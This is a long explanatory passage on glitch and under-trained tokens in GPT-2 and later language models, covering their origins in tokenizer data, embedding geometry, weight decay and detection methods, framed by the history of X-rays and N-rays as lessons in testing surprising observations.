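On 8 November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was studying cathode rays, which are streams of particles in an evacuated tube, when a chemically coated screen some distance away began to glow. He had shielded the tube, so the screen should have stayed dark. According to Kuhn, at least one other investigator had seen such a glow without recognising its importance. Röntgen spent seven weeks varying the conditions and found that the cause of the glow travelled in straight lines from the tube, cast shadows and, unlike cathode rays, did not bend in a magnetic field.

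The discovery was still hard to accept, and Lord Kelvin at first called it an elaborate hoax. Many laboratories had similar tubes, so if Röntgen was right, other physicists must have been producing the rays for years without knowing it. Having the tubes also made it easy for them to check his claim. The rays left marks on photographic plates, so confirming them didn't depend on anyone's judgement of a faint glow. The physicist William Crookes had already been puzzled by plates that fogged for no apparent reason.

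Eight years later René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, announced another new radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. He had been using a small electric spark to test whether X-rays are polarised, and thought that something other than X-rays was making the spark brighter. He and others soon reported N-rays from bent iron, tempered steel and bricks that had lain in the sun. Skeptic magazine notes that several other laboratories, mostly in France, reported them too.

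N-rays had apparently been replicated in many settings and with more than one detector, since experimenters also used faintly glowing screens. But these methods shared a weakness, because each relied on someone who knew what to expect to judge by eye, in a dark room, whether a dim light had become slightly brighter. Bogen and Woodward attribute the mistake partly to the observers' readiness to believe in a new kind of radiation, which came from the recent discovery of other kinds and from French nationalism.

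The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in September 1904. Blondlot was using a prism to spread the N-rays into a spectrum and reading off the positions where a glowing line looked brightest. In the dark, Wood removed the prism. According to the American Physical Society's *September 1904*, Blondlot didn't know this and kept reporting the same pattern. Wood's own letter, reprinted by the wiki Kook Science under *N ray*, describes another check. He asked the experimenter and his assistant to use the screen to work out which way round he had placed the prism. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue.

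The missing prism shows that the spectrum Blondlot reported could not have come from rays bending in the prism, though it doesn't prove that his apparatus gave off no radiation. Wood also couldn't see any of the changes in brightness. Blondlot's photographs of the spark didn't convince him either, because the experimenter moved the plate back and forth by hand, knew which exposures were supposed to be brighter, and could have held those a fraction of a second longer without meaning to.

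### Five tests

None of these works gives a checklist, so the list below draws on several of them and on what went right and wrong in the historical cases.

1. The result repeats. One reading may come from causes that will never coincide again.
2. It survives changes of wording and setting. Some changes will remove even a real effect, but then researchers should be able to find out why, as they did with 'rawdownload'.
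3. A control rules out an artifact. The experimenter takes away the supposed cause and leaves everything else alone, as Wood did with the prism. If the result stays, something else produced it.
4. It shows up by a second, independent method. Hacking's example is a pattern of dense bodies in cells that many kinds of microscope reveal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* endorses his view that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if quite different physical systems produced the same pattern by accident. Burian's later paper, *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*, makes a similar point about cooperation between sciences, which can correct the systematic biases of each. The methods must not share the same likely source of error, which is where the evidence for N-rays fell short.
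5. Its explanation predicts new cases. Dufay's rule told him how a material that he had never classified should behave towards a silk thread.

A single completion in which davinci-instruct-beta responded to ' guiActiveUn' with "You are a banana" would not show how often the model gives this answer. Even if it did so only once in a thousand runs, someone who collected a thousand completions would have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A catalogue of selected examples like Rumbelow and Watkins's could therefore include very rare answers, although they did repeat this prompt and got the banana answer again.

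The second test shows that the way we describe a result matters. The exact words of a completion may well disappear if the prompt uses a different type of quotation mark. "The model fails to repeat ' guiActiveUn'" is a better candidate, because ChatGPT failed on this token too. We can't tell from a single completion which description is stable.

The single answer "banana" also has no control. The model might have answered an ordinary word in the same prompt just as strangely. The sweep of the vocabulary made this unlikely, but the one answer could not show that. A second method might compare the probability the model gives the correct token with those it gives its wrong answers, or examine the token's vectors where the developer has released them. The answer also gives no basis for predicting which other tokens will fail.

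A single completion can refute a universal claim, such as that the model always repeats a string on request, and it proves that the model can give that answer to a harmless prompt. Beyond that, it is mainly a reason to run the prompt again.

### Whether the tests only work in hindsight

One could object that this makes discovery look much tidier than it is. Röntgen's glowing screen and Blondlot's brighter spark both began as small, unexpected changes in light, seen by competent physicists. Neither man could have known then whether his observation would pass the tests. A rule to ignore oddities until they had passed would have stopped both men and delayed the discovery of X-rays.

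Some of the literature supports this objection. Feest notes that later knowledge affects which skills count as relevant. If the objects an astronomer was good at identifying had turned out to be artifacts of the telescope, the astronomer would still have had a skill, but perhaps not one of any scientific interest. Steinle (2002) opens *Challenging Established Concepts* by observing that experiments are less well defined in newer fields. Dufay couldn't have controlled for the kind of electricity in his gold leaf before he knew there were two kinds.

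But researchers can explore an oddity before it passes these tests, and use the tests to decide what to try next and how much to claim in the meantime. Repetition, variation and simple controls need little theory, so researchers can start on them the same day. Dufay could test whether colour mattered without knowing what electricity was, and Wood spent only a little over three hours watching experiments in Nancy. An independent method and successful predictions usually take longer because they require some idea of what the effect is.

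This leaves the researcher with no way to choose between two equally strange observations at the start, so the choice may depend on curiosity or on which is easier to test. But it limits how much work a bad choice wastes. Blondlot could have asked an assistant to remove the prism without telling him before he published any measurements made with it.

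## How unused strings got into the vocabulary

GPT-2's vocabulary and its training text may have come from different collections. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that many glitch tokens looked like scraps of online shops' code, Reddit threads or computer game logs. They suggested that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from web text that contained a lot of this material, and later trained its models on more carefully selected text. A string could then be common enough to get its own vocabulary entry but rare or missing in the text the model learned from.

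OpenAI has not released the text used to build the vocabulary, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. The explanation also doesn't cover every rarely seen token. Some are fragments that longer tokens have replaced, and others are single bytes that GPT-2's designers included whether or not any text used them.

### One vocabulary, several models

If the mismatch matters, a vocabulary should have more under-trained tokens in models trained on other text. Land and Bartolo's results for two shared vocabularies allow this comparison. In each model, they tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that would lead the model to repeat an ordinary token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

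| Vocabulary | Model | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's | GPT-2 Medium | 49 of 999 tested |
| GPT-2's | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2's | Phi-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2's | GPT-J | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX's | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX's | Pythia 6.7B | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX's | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 of 993 |

Phi-2 and GPT-J, which borrowed GPT-2's vocabulary, have more under-trained tokens than GPT-2. Land and Bartolo confirmed ' SolidGoldMagikarp' as under-trained in both borrowing models but not in GPT-2, though their threshold was strict, and a token that narrowly misses it can still cause errors. OLMo, which borrowed GPT-NeoX's vocabulary, has more than ten times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-NeoX. Both vocabularies show the expected pattern, but the mismatch between vocabulary and training data may not account for the whole gap, because the models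 also differ in size and in how training treats unused vectors.

StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, allows a more direct check because its developers published the text they used to build the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo searched it for the sources of some odd tokens. Several long ones came from a single document that repeated a string of run-together Latin filler to show how long a Java variable name can be. 'Ostschwizertütsch', which refers to a Swiss German dialect, came from one file of solutions to a Wordle game. One document was enough in each case, so Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much a single document can add to the count for a merge.

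### Fragments and stray bytes

Fragments like "safeguar" stay in a vocabulary even when the model learns from the same text the vocabulary was built from. GPT-2's vocabulary contains ' practition' (token 17629), ' practitioners' (24068) and ' practitioner' (32110). The numbers follow the order of the merges, so ' practition' came first, and the two longer tokens then replaced it nearly everywhere it occurred. In *A new class of glitch tokens*, the LessWrong author Lao Mein searched for ' practition' in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, and found only 13 examples. They were mostly misspellings, words broken in the wrong place and forms of the rare verb "practitioning".

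Lao Mein was puzzled that the tokenizer splits the misspelling ' practitionerr' into ' practition' and 'err' instead of using the longer token ' practitioner' followed by 'r'. The order of the merges explains this. 'err' is token 8056, so the tokenizer forms it long before it reaches the merge of ' practition' with 'er', and by then no separate 'er' is left.

Token numbers can also help identify fragments. ' TheNitrome' is token 42089 and ' TheNitromeFan' is 42090. The program formed ' TheNitrome' and then added 'Fan' in the very next merge, because 'Fan' followed it so often. In similar training text, ' TheNitrome' would therefore almost never appear without 'Fan'.

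The token IDs of 'GoldMagikarp' (42202) and ' SolidGoldMagikarp' (43453) are much further apart. The reason may be that the username occurred both with and without a space in front. Both forms contain 'GoldMagikarp', but only the one with the space could produce the full token, which would therefore have had a lower count and been merged later. Lao Mein guessed that the program had processed more of this user's posts later on, but this is less likely because byte-pair encoding counts the whole sample before each merge.

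Land and Bartolo found few under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX and Pythia. Their examples are 'FFIRMED', ' taxp' and ' affidav', which look like pieces of "AFFIRMED", "taxpayer" and "affidavit". Training the tokenizer and the model on the same text seems to remove most of the stray usernames and code, but it can't prevent fragments.

GPT-2 has a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, but 13 of these tokens never occur in valid text because UTF-8, the standard text encoding on the web, doesn't use those bytes. UTF-8 encodes characters outside the basic Latin set as several bytes each, so merging bytes can also create tokens that are only parts of characters.

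The control characters, such as the tab and the carriage return, are harder to explain because they occur in ordinary files. Land and Bartolo nevertheless found that every control character in GPT-2 except the newline appeared untrained. They suspect that OpenAI normalised its training text but did not do the same to users' prompts. A different processing error may explain why the vocabulary of Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, contains 'nConsequently' and 'nInterestingly'. Programmers write a newline as "\n", and a program that lost the backslash would leave an n attached to the next word.

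### Where the strings came from

People have found most of the famous glitch tokens in real files or on real websites, but nobody has shown that OpenAI's sample contained those particular sources.

| Tokens | Origin | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| ' TheNitromeFan', ' SolidGoldMagikarp', ' Smartstocks' | Users of the Reddit forum r/counting | Documented |
| 'TPPStreamerBot' | A Reddit bot | Documented by its creator |
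| ' externalToEVA', ' guiIcon', 'srfN' | Files of the game Kerbal Space Program | Documented |
| 'quickShip', 'inventoryQuantity', 'catentry' | Code of online shops | Documented |
| ' Leilan', ' Mechdragon', '龍喚士' | The mobile game Puzzle & Dragons | Documented |
| ' gmaxwell' | Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell | Person documented, reason a guess |
| 'natureconservancy', 'assetsadobe' | Pages from nature.org | Guess |
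| '?????-?????-' | Possibly an encoding error | Unknown |

The members of r/counting count upwards together, one number per post, and reached nearly five million in almost a decade. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's post found several of the tokens in a list that appeared to belong to a bot maintaining the forum's leaderboard. Watkins tweeted that six of the tokens were usernames from its top ten, according to a news report excerpted in *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words*. The top user was davidjl123, with 163,477 posts. Willison writes only that the token ' davidjl' "might refer to" this user, but GPT-2's rules don't let letters merge with numbers, which would explain why the token lacks the "123".

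This forum illustrates how filtering could separate the two texts. Its posts repeatedly put the same few usernames into a Reddit collection, but each post contains little besides a number. Another commenter suggested that the usernames became tokens because of the full collection, and that OpenAI later filtered out comments with little text. Some of these posts may have survived, however. ChatGPT repeated ' TheNitromeFan' as "182" and at one point ' Smartstocks' as "406". These answers are easier to explain if the names occasionally appeared beside numbers in the training text than if they never appeared, though two answers are weak evidence.

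TPPStreamerBot also posted automatically. Its creator explained in the comments that the bot monitored the chat of Twitch Plays Pokémon, a game that thousands of viewers controlled together, and copied the streamer's messages to an update feed on Reddit.

Templates and log files produce even more repetition. Kerbal Space Program, a game about building rockets, accounts for ten of the glitch tokens, and its save files repeat property names such as 'srfN'. Several shop tokens turned up together in the source code of a page selling a dress. Their token numbers support a common origin. In Rumbelow and Watkins's lists, 'quickShip' is token 39752, 'isSpecialOrderable' is 39755 and 'inventoryQuantity' is 39756. Strings that always occur in the same template have the same count, so their merges come close together and they get nearby token numbers.

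The tokens ' Leilan', 'aterasu' and 'uyomi' come from the game Puzzle & Dragons. Leilan is a character in the game, and the other two are the ends of the names of the Japanese deities Amaterasu and Tsukuyomi. The token '龍喚士' means "dragon caller" and appears often on the game's Japanese website. The token 'サーティワン', "thirty-one", seemed unrelated until a reader recalled that the game had once run a promotion with the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins, known in Japan as "31", and that the names of seven characters in the game began with the token. It is still unclear why the sample used to build the vocabulary contained so much text about the game.

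Some early guesses were wrong. A web search for 'cffffcc' led Watkins to a YouTube playlist and a toy-unboxing video. When Lao Mein gave the string to GPT-2, the model almost always continued it as "cffffcc00" followed by code. World of Warcraft players use "cffffcc00" as a colour code in chat messages. Watkins had also traced 'EngineDebug' to a cheat in an old paintball game, but Lao Mein found it inside a longer name in an error log from another game, RimWorld. Both strings have many possible sources online, so a web search alone can easily find the wrong one.

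Greg Maxwell commented on Rumbelow and Watkins's post with a guess about his own token. He and the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd had both received a lot of abuse on Reddit. If the sample used to build the vocabulary included those comments, he thought, OpenAI might have removed text about the two men after an early model began to defame them. Other commenters disputed this. Many completions for the token ' petertodd' mention Bitcoin and blockchains, which suggests that any such removal was incomplete.

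### Counting tokens in OpenWebText

Lao Mein also checked the whole vocabulary against OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, to find the text around each glitch token. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's post had already plotted token frequencies from this collection in 2023. Lao Mein ran all 20,610 of its archive files through GPT-2's tokenizer, recorded which tokens occurred in each file, and extracted the text around tokens that occurred in very few files.

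Lao Mein tested many of the tokens with low or zero counts and reported that most of them behaved as glitch tokens, and that most documented glitch tokens had low counts. Lao Mein gave no percentages, so the strength of the match is hard to judge.

For several tokens Lao Mein also gave the number of occurrences in each file, which add up as follows.

| Token | Files | Occurrences | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
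| 'ÃÂ' repeated to 64 characters | 26 | 9,468 | Damaged comments on archive.org |
| '@#&' | 25 | 3,331 | A script for a Minecraft mod |
| 'ÛÛ' | 3 | 1,143 | Descriptions of pirated games |
| 'UCHIJ' | 5 | 880 | Minecraft crash logs |
| 'catentry' | 4 | 456 | Inventory code |
| 'EngineDebug' | 3 | 303 | Game error logs |
| 'EStreamFrame', 'assetsadobe', '?????-?????-' | 0 | 0 | None found in the collection |

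The tokens in the first six rows appear in few files but occur many times in total, and byte-pair encoding uses only the total. For example, '@#&' appears in 25 files. In 24 of them it occurs between one and four times, usually as a censored swear word, and in the other it occurs 3,299 times.

The most extreme case is the runs of 'ÃÂ', characters that typically appear when software reads text with the wrong encoding. The vocabulary has separate tokens for runs of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 characters. The lengths double because once 'ÃÂ' is a unit, the most frequent pair in a long run is that unit next to itself, and the merged unit then pairs with itself in the same way. The 9,468 runs of 64 characters come to about 606,000 characters, and one page alone had about 200,000. Lao Mein found runs this long only on archive.org and concluded that the site was probably the reason for the longer tokens.

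This complicates the idea that filtering made the two texts differ. OpenWebText imitates GPT-2's training data, so if the original had similar contents, GPT-2 saw 'catentry' hundreds of times, though only in a few nearly identical contexts. Lao Mein considers it unlikely that OpenAI excluded most glitch tokens from training. OpenWebText can't confirm this, because OpenAI may have removed pages that the recreation kept. Tokens with a count of zero, such as 'EStreamFrame', fit the mismatch explanation better, since their strings must have appeared in the text used to build the vocabulary. OpenWebText is also weak evidence about GPT-3, which gave the strangest answers, because GPT-3 learned mostly from a wider crawl of the web.

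No source for '?????-?????-' has turned up. The shorter '?????-' occurs in three files, apparently where a web page failed to display an embedded tweet. The original tweet was in Hindi, so the question marks may have replaced characters that some program could not handle. GPT-2 responds oddly even when either token is the entire prompt, which Lao Mein saw with almost no other glitch token.

Other exceptions show that file counts don't reliably predict which tokens fail. '.[' is on the list of glitch tokens but occurs in 20,604 of the 20,610 files, mostly where a footnote number follows a sentence in text from Wikipedia. Watkins regarded such punctuation tokens as borderline cases, and they may fail only because they look so strange on their own. Among the fragments, ' practition' (13 files) and 'ortunately' (14) behave as glitch tokens, while ' volunte' (34) and ' behavi' (65) mostly don't.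 Lao Mein took this as a sign of a cutoff at around 15 files, but 'cffff' is a glitch token and occurs in 156.

Lao Mein answers that context matters more than the raw count. If a token doesn't help the model predict what comes next, the model learns in training to ignore it, and a request to repeat that token then directs all the attention to something the model normally skips. The counts can explain how 'catentry' got into the vocabulary, but testing Lao Mein's explanation requires looking at what training did to the token's vectors.

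## Under-trained tokens as the explanation

A token that never occurs in the training text still has an embedding and an unembedding, and training affects the two very differently. Press and Wolf's formulas for a single training step roughly predict what happens to each. The predictions are easiest to follow in an untied model.

### The embedding only shrinks

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the model's error. The gradient is zero for the embedding of a token that never appears in the training data, because the model never looks that embedding up.

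The only other force on it is weight decay, a common setting that multiplies weights by a number slightly below 1 at every step to keep them small. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, an embedding e that starts at e₀ becomes, after t steps,

eₜ = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ e₀

Suppose η is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, so that each step removes 0.003% of the vector. After 10,000 steps 74% of its length is left, after 100,000 steps 5%, and after 200,000 steps a quarter of one percent. Its direction never changes. (Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so a real embedding would shrink more slowly towards the end.)

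The open models differ in how they apply weight decay, which gives a rough test of this account. Land and Bartolo found embeddings near zero for untrained tokens in OLMo v1.7, which applies decay to all embeddings, but not in OLMo v1, which applies none. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply it only to weights that the current batch uses, and their embeddings of unseen tokens stayed short but did not approach zero.

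A cleaner test needs tokens that certainly never occurred in training. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used the spare rows that developers add to round up the size of the table. No text can select these rows. MiniCPM5 has no spare rows, so the paper used 478 reserved tokens for that model instead.

| Model | Median length, never-used rows | Median length, ordinary tokens |
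|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.02 | 1.60 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 0 | 0.81 |

Zhang and colleagues then looked at the 128 single-byte tokens outside the basic Latin set. In all four models, the only ones with embeddings far shorter than usual were the 13 that UTF-8 never uses. Three valid bytes never appeared in the researchers' 540 MB text sample but had embeddings of normal length, presumably because the models' much larger training collections contained them.

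But the length of an embedding is a poor guide to how often a token occurred. Length increases with frequency only up to a point, and in three of the four models it falls for the most common tokens. When Zhang and colleagues used length to estimate the frequency of the valid bytes, their estimates for two models were 50 to 60 times too low. A very short embedding is good evidence that the model wasn't trained on the token, but a moderately short one may belong to a very common token.

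### The unembedding keeps moving

The unembedding of an unseen token moves at every step. Since the token is never the correct answer, its gradient is always pᵢh, where h is the final state and pᵢ the probability the model gives token i. A step of plain gradient descent therefore changes its unembedding uᵢ to

(1 − ηλ)uᵢ − ηpᵢh

with pᵢh averaged over the positions in the batch. The states vary from position to position, but they usually have a shared component. The variations partly cancel out over many steps, while the shared component adds up, so all the unseen tokens drift in roughly the same direction, away from the average state.

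In two dimensions, suppose the average state is (2, 1) and two unseen tokens start with the random unembeddings (0.3, −0.1) and (−0.2, 0.2). These point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.89. If the pushes on each add up to (−2, −1), the vectors end at (−1.7, −1.1) and (−2.2, −0.8), with a similarity of 0.97. The first token's logit for the average state falls from 0.5 to −4.5. If the other logits stay the same, its probability becomes about 150 times smaller, so later pushes on it are much weaker.

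*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) offers experimental evidence that this push matters. It splits the gradient for a rare token into three parts. The first pulls the token's vector towards states where that token is the right answer, the second pushes it away from states where a different rare token is right, and the third pushes it away from states where a common token is right. When the researchers switched off parts of the gradient during training, they found that the third part caused most of the crowding of vectors.

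Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, proved a result about the distance between two unseen tokens. If no final state is longer than r, and p is the highest probability that the model gives either token on any example, then one step of gradient descent changes the distance between their unembeddings by at most the factor

1 − ηλ + ηr²p

The distance must therefore shrink whenever r²p is less than λ. If r² = 1,000 and λ = 0.1, it must shrink whenever p is below 0.0001. A new model that spreads its probability evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives each one about 0.00002, so two unseen tokens can start converging almost immediately.

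This bound is cautious because it allows for the pushes driving the two tokens apart. When the steps are small, the pushes bring the tokens together. The token with the higher score for a given state also has the higher probability, so it gets the stronger push away from that state. This may be why Lazić and colleagues still saw unseen tokens cluster when they turned weight decay off. Their proof covers plain gradient descent. For AdamW, the more complicated optimiser that developers normally use, they have only experimental results.

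In a tied model, each token has a single vector for both input and output, so this output-side drift also determines an unseen token's input embedding.

### Reproducing the failure

Lazić and colleagues also deliberately produced something very like a glitch token. They trained small tied models on logic puzzles of the form "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?" and kept 100 tokens out of the training data. Each puzzle came with a written chain of reasoning, so the model had to copy the names in the puzzle to answer properly.

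The standard model did well with names that appeared in training and failed when one or more of the names were held-out tokens. It either ignored the unseen token or replaced it with a name from training. ChatGPT did both with glitch tokens in 2023, but in this experiment the researchers knew the tokens had never occurred in training.

They then froze the vectors at their random starting values throughout training. The models still never saw the held-out tokens, but they could now use them, especially with an added mechanism that copies embeddings directly from the prompt. So the failure depends partly on what training does to the token's vector and partly on how the rest of the network learns never to output such tokens, rather than on the token's novelty alone.

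Google's Gemma 3 models show a milder version of the same clustering. Their vocabulary includes 99 tokens that the developers deliberately left unused. In the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, the vectors of these tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.78, against 0.09 for randomly chosen ordinary tokens. In the largest, with 27 billion parameters, the figures are 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on their puzzles, it needed about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the unused tokens as names, but fewer than 500 with letters or English adjectives.

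All 478 of MiniCPM5's reserved tokens have the same unembedding. This looks like an even more extreme case, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because rows that start out identical would receive identical updates and stay identical.

### Distance from the centroid

Rumbelow and Watkins had earlier suggested that a token was hard for a model to repeat because its vector lay close to the centroid. The table lists the distances they published for three models beside each model's score in their three-example copying test.

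| | GPT-J | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Untied | Tied | Tied |
| Mean distance from centroid, all tokens | 1.00 | 3.39 | 1.84 |
| Typical glitch token | ' SolidGoldMagikarp' | ' externalToEVA' | ' TheNitrome' |
| Its distance from centroid | 0.06 | 1.53 | 3.32 |
| Glitch tokens repeated | 17 of 85 | 18 of 85 | 43 of 85 |

GPT-J fits the idea very well. In GPT-2 small, ' externalToEVA' is the closest token to the centroid, but 'inventoryQuantity' and 'natureconservancy' are among the farthest, at distances of more than 5. GPT-2 XL shows the reverse pattern, with everyday tokens such as " It" and " That" nearest the centroid and 'rawdownload' and ' TheNitrome' among the farthest.

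GPT-2 XL also repeated the most glitch tokens, as expected if closeness to the centroid makes tokens hard to repeat. But the three models differ in size, training text and weight tying as well, and GPT-2 XL still failed to repeat half of the tokens even though they were far from its centroid.

Within each list, though, the tokens are all at nearly the same distance from the centroid. The 21 closest tokens in GPT-2 small lie between 1.531 and 1.537, the 20 farthest in GPT-2 XL between 3.321 and 3.340, and the 19 closest in GPT-J between 0.062 and 0.064. Tokens bunched together would produce this pattern, although equal distances don't prove that they are bunched. The gradient argument predicts such a bunch in the tied models, but not its distance from the centroid, which depends on where the other tokens end up. In GPT-J, which is untied, embeddings that had shrunk almost to zero would also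 be at nearly the same distance from the centroid.

The lists include a control group, though Rumbelow and Watkins didn't use it as one. Tokens 124, 125 and 177 to 187 in GPT-2's vocabulary stand for the 13 bytes that valid text can't contain. Ten of these tokens are on the GPT-J list alongside ' SolidGoldMagikarp', six are on the list of tokens closest to the centroid for GPT-2 small, and two are on the list of tokens farthest from it for GPT-2 XL. So in each model, some of the famous strings are about as far from the centroid as tokens that can't appear in valid text.

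Rumbelow and Watkins also suggested that the glitch tokens had stayed close to their random starting values, and that different starting values might explain the differences between the models. This explanation fits the embeddings of an untied model fairly well. But GPT-2 is tied, and the output side moves every vector throughout training, so the starting values can't be the full explanation.

### Tokens that can never score highest

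Closeness to the centroid could matter for a purely geometric reason. Suppose a token's unembedding u is a weighted average of the unembeddings of other tokens, so that u = Σ wᵢuᵢ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Then for every possible final state h,

h · u = Σ wᵢ(h · uᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ (h · uᵢ)

An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers being averaged, so some other token always scores at least as high as this token. At temperature 0, the model can therefore write this token only if there is an exact tie. In mathematical terms, u is inside the convex hull of the other points, the shape formed by stretching a skin tightly around them. The argument is about unembeddings, but in a tied model these are also the embeddings, so the model may be unable to write a token near the centre of the embeddings.

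The three-word vocabulary from the first section illustrates this. Its unembeddings were (1, 1) for " hug", (1, 0) for " pun" and (−1, 0) for " bun". A fourth token at their average would have the unembedding (⅓, ⅓). For h = (2, 1), the first three tokens score 3, 2 and −2, and the fourth scores 1, which is the average of those three scores.

To look for such tokens in a real vocabulary, one can choose many random directions for h and record which token wins each time. In the small example, " hug" would win in 32% of directions, " pun" in 25%, " bun" in 43% and the fourth token in none. A token that wins even once is definitely outside the hull of the others, but a token that never wins may be outside it too. If the fourth token moved to (0, 0.51), slightly outside the triangle, it would win in only about a quarter of one percent of directions, and a hundred random tries would probably miss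 it. The risk of such misses is much greater with 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions. Linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, can determine exactly whether each token is inside the hull of the others.

The argument can't cover all glitch tokens. The point farthest from the centroid is always a corner of the hull, because no other point extends as far in that direction. In GPT-2 XL the farthest token is 'rawdownload', so it would score highest in some direction, and geometry alone doesn't prevent the model from writing it. The argument also doesn't apply to GPT-J, because its published distances don't describe its unembeddings and because it adds a separate constant to each token's score, which could give even an average token the highest score. Davinci-instruct-beta sometimes wrote 'SpaceEngineers' or ' Dragonbound' when asked for something else, so it could write those tokens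 too.

Land and Bartolo suggest that if the unembeddings of unseen tokens share a direction, the model can learn to add a component pointing the opposite way to its final state, which gives all those tokens very low scores. Such a token needn't be impossible to output. It could still get the highest score in some states, but the model has learned to avoid them. Even if a prompt pushed the state towards one of these tokens, others with similar unembeddings would score almost as high. This might be why davinci-instruct-beta sometimes answered a request for one glitch token with another, though nobody has tested it on that model.

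### From an oddity to a measurement

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo turned these ideas into a procedure that works on any model with public weights. In untied models they ranked tokens by the length of their embeddings, with the shortest first. In tied models they started from reference tokens that training had almost certainly never used, such as reserved entries or impossible bytes. They averaged the unembeddings of these tokens to get a reference vector u_ref, then ranked every token i by its cosine distance from it:

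distanceᵢ = 1 − (uᵢ · u_ref) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖u_ref‖)

For the two unseen tokens in the earlier example, the reference vector is (−1.95, −0.95). The distance from this vector would be less than 0.01 for a third unseen token that had drifted to (−1.9, −1.2), and about 1.9 for the ordinary token " hug", at (1, 1).

These rankings have no natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo also tested the top 2% of tokens in each model with three prompts. The first showed a device that repeats its input exactly, with many examples using the token itself. The second asked an assistant what the token meant, and the third repeated the token over and over. They counted a token as confirmed only if its probability stayed below 1% in all three continuations.

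They found under-trained tokens in all 24 models in their main results. They typically confirmed 5–50% of the tokens they tested as under-trained, which amounted to about 0.1–1% of the vocabulary, but some models were well outside this range.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | 1,280 | 6 | 0.01% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 | 0.03% |
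| Command R | 255,029 | 5,012 | 306 | 0.12% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

The method tests only 2% of a vocabulary, so it can't confirm more than that. In Qwen1.5 32B, 83% of the tested tokens were confirmed, so there may well be more under-trained tokens among those that weren't tested. The two Gemma models have vocabularies of the same size, but the smaller model has four times as many confirmed tokens, so the count depends on the model as well as the vocabulary.

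The most convincing check used OLMo v1.7, whose developers had counted how often each token occurred in the first pass through the training text. All of Land and Bartolo's indicators correlated strongly with these counts across ten orders of magnitude. Land and Bartolo also ran their prompts on all 49,575 suitable tokens in OLMo's vocabulary and confirmed 191 as under-trained. Testing only the top 2% had found 175, or 92% as many. In OLMo, largely the same tokens stand out in the training counts, the vectors and the outputs. Most of the other models have no public counts, so the conclusion that a confirmed token was rare in training rests on the vectors and on the comparison with OLMo.

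Land and Bartolo describe the relation between the indicators and the model's behaviour as noisy, and errors can go in both directions. Jamba's start-of-text marker is clearly well trained, but the model never has to predict it because it occurs only at the start. The prompts never raised its probability above about one in 100 million, so a test based on output alone would wrongly class it as under-trained. Some tokens that pass the strict 1% threshold still cause errors in ordinary use. Land and Bartolo also tried two more elaborate versions of the cosine measure, which first remove what all the vectors have in common. On Gemma 2B, one led to 3,310 confirmed tokens and the other to 2,889, compared with 3,161 for the simple version. Neither was consistently better across models.

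### Planting tokens as a control

The method for tied models depends on reference tokens that training never used, and in a finished model a researcher has to guess which tokens those are. Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025), in *MUTANT*, avoided this problem by adding dummy tokens to the vocabulary before training and keeping them out of the training text.

They were comparing two vocabularies of about 200,000 tokens, designed mainly for Indian languages. The vocabularies shared their first 180,000 entries. One filled the remaining 20,000 places by continuing ordinary byte-pair encoding, which by then was adding rare pieces of words. The other allowed merges across spaces, so it added common phrases such as "in the morning". The researchers trained a tied model with 1 billion parameters on each vocabulary, averaged the vectors of the dummy tokens and looked at the tokens closest to this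 average, varying the number from 10 to 400. These included far fewer of the phrases than of the word pieces.

This makes sense, since a common phrase gives the model many more chances to learn its token than a rare fragment does. But Rana and colleagues counted only nearby vectors and didn't ask the models to repeat the tokens, so some of the tokens they counted as likely under-trained might work well in practice. They also compared only the last tenth of the two vocabularies, so they didn't measure how many such tokens each model had in total.

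### Rare, repetitive and never seen

Lao Mein's counts seem to conflict with this explanation, since a glitch token such as 'catentry' appears hundreds of times in OpenWebText, though only in near-identical code. The gradient formula may reconcile them. When 'catentry' is the correct next token, the pull on its unembedding is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it. Once the model has learned the template and p reaches 99%, each further repetition has only a hundredth of the effect it would have with p near zero. Hundreds of copies of the same template could therefore teach the model less about a token than a few dozen varied sentences. Raw counts don't reflect this difference, and the correlation in OLMo, though strong, isn't precise enough to rule it out for individual tokens.

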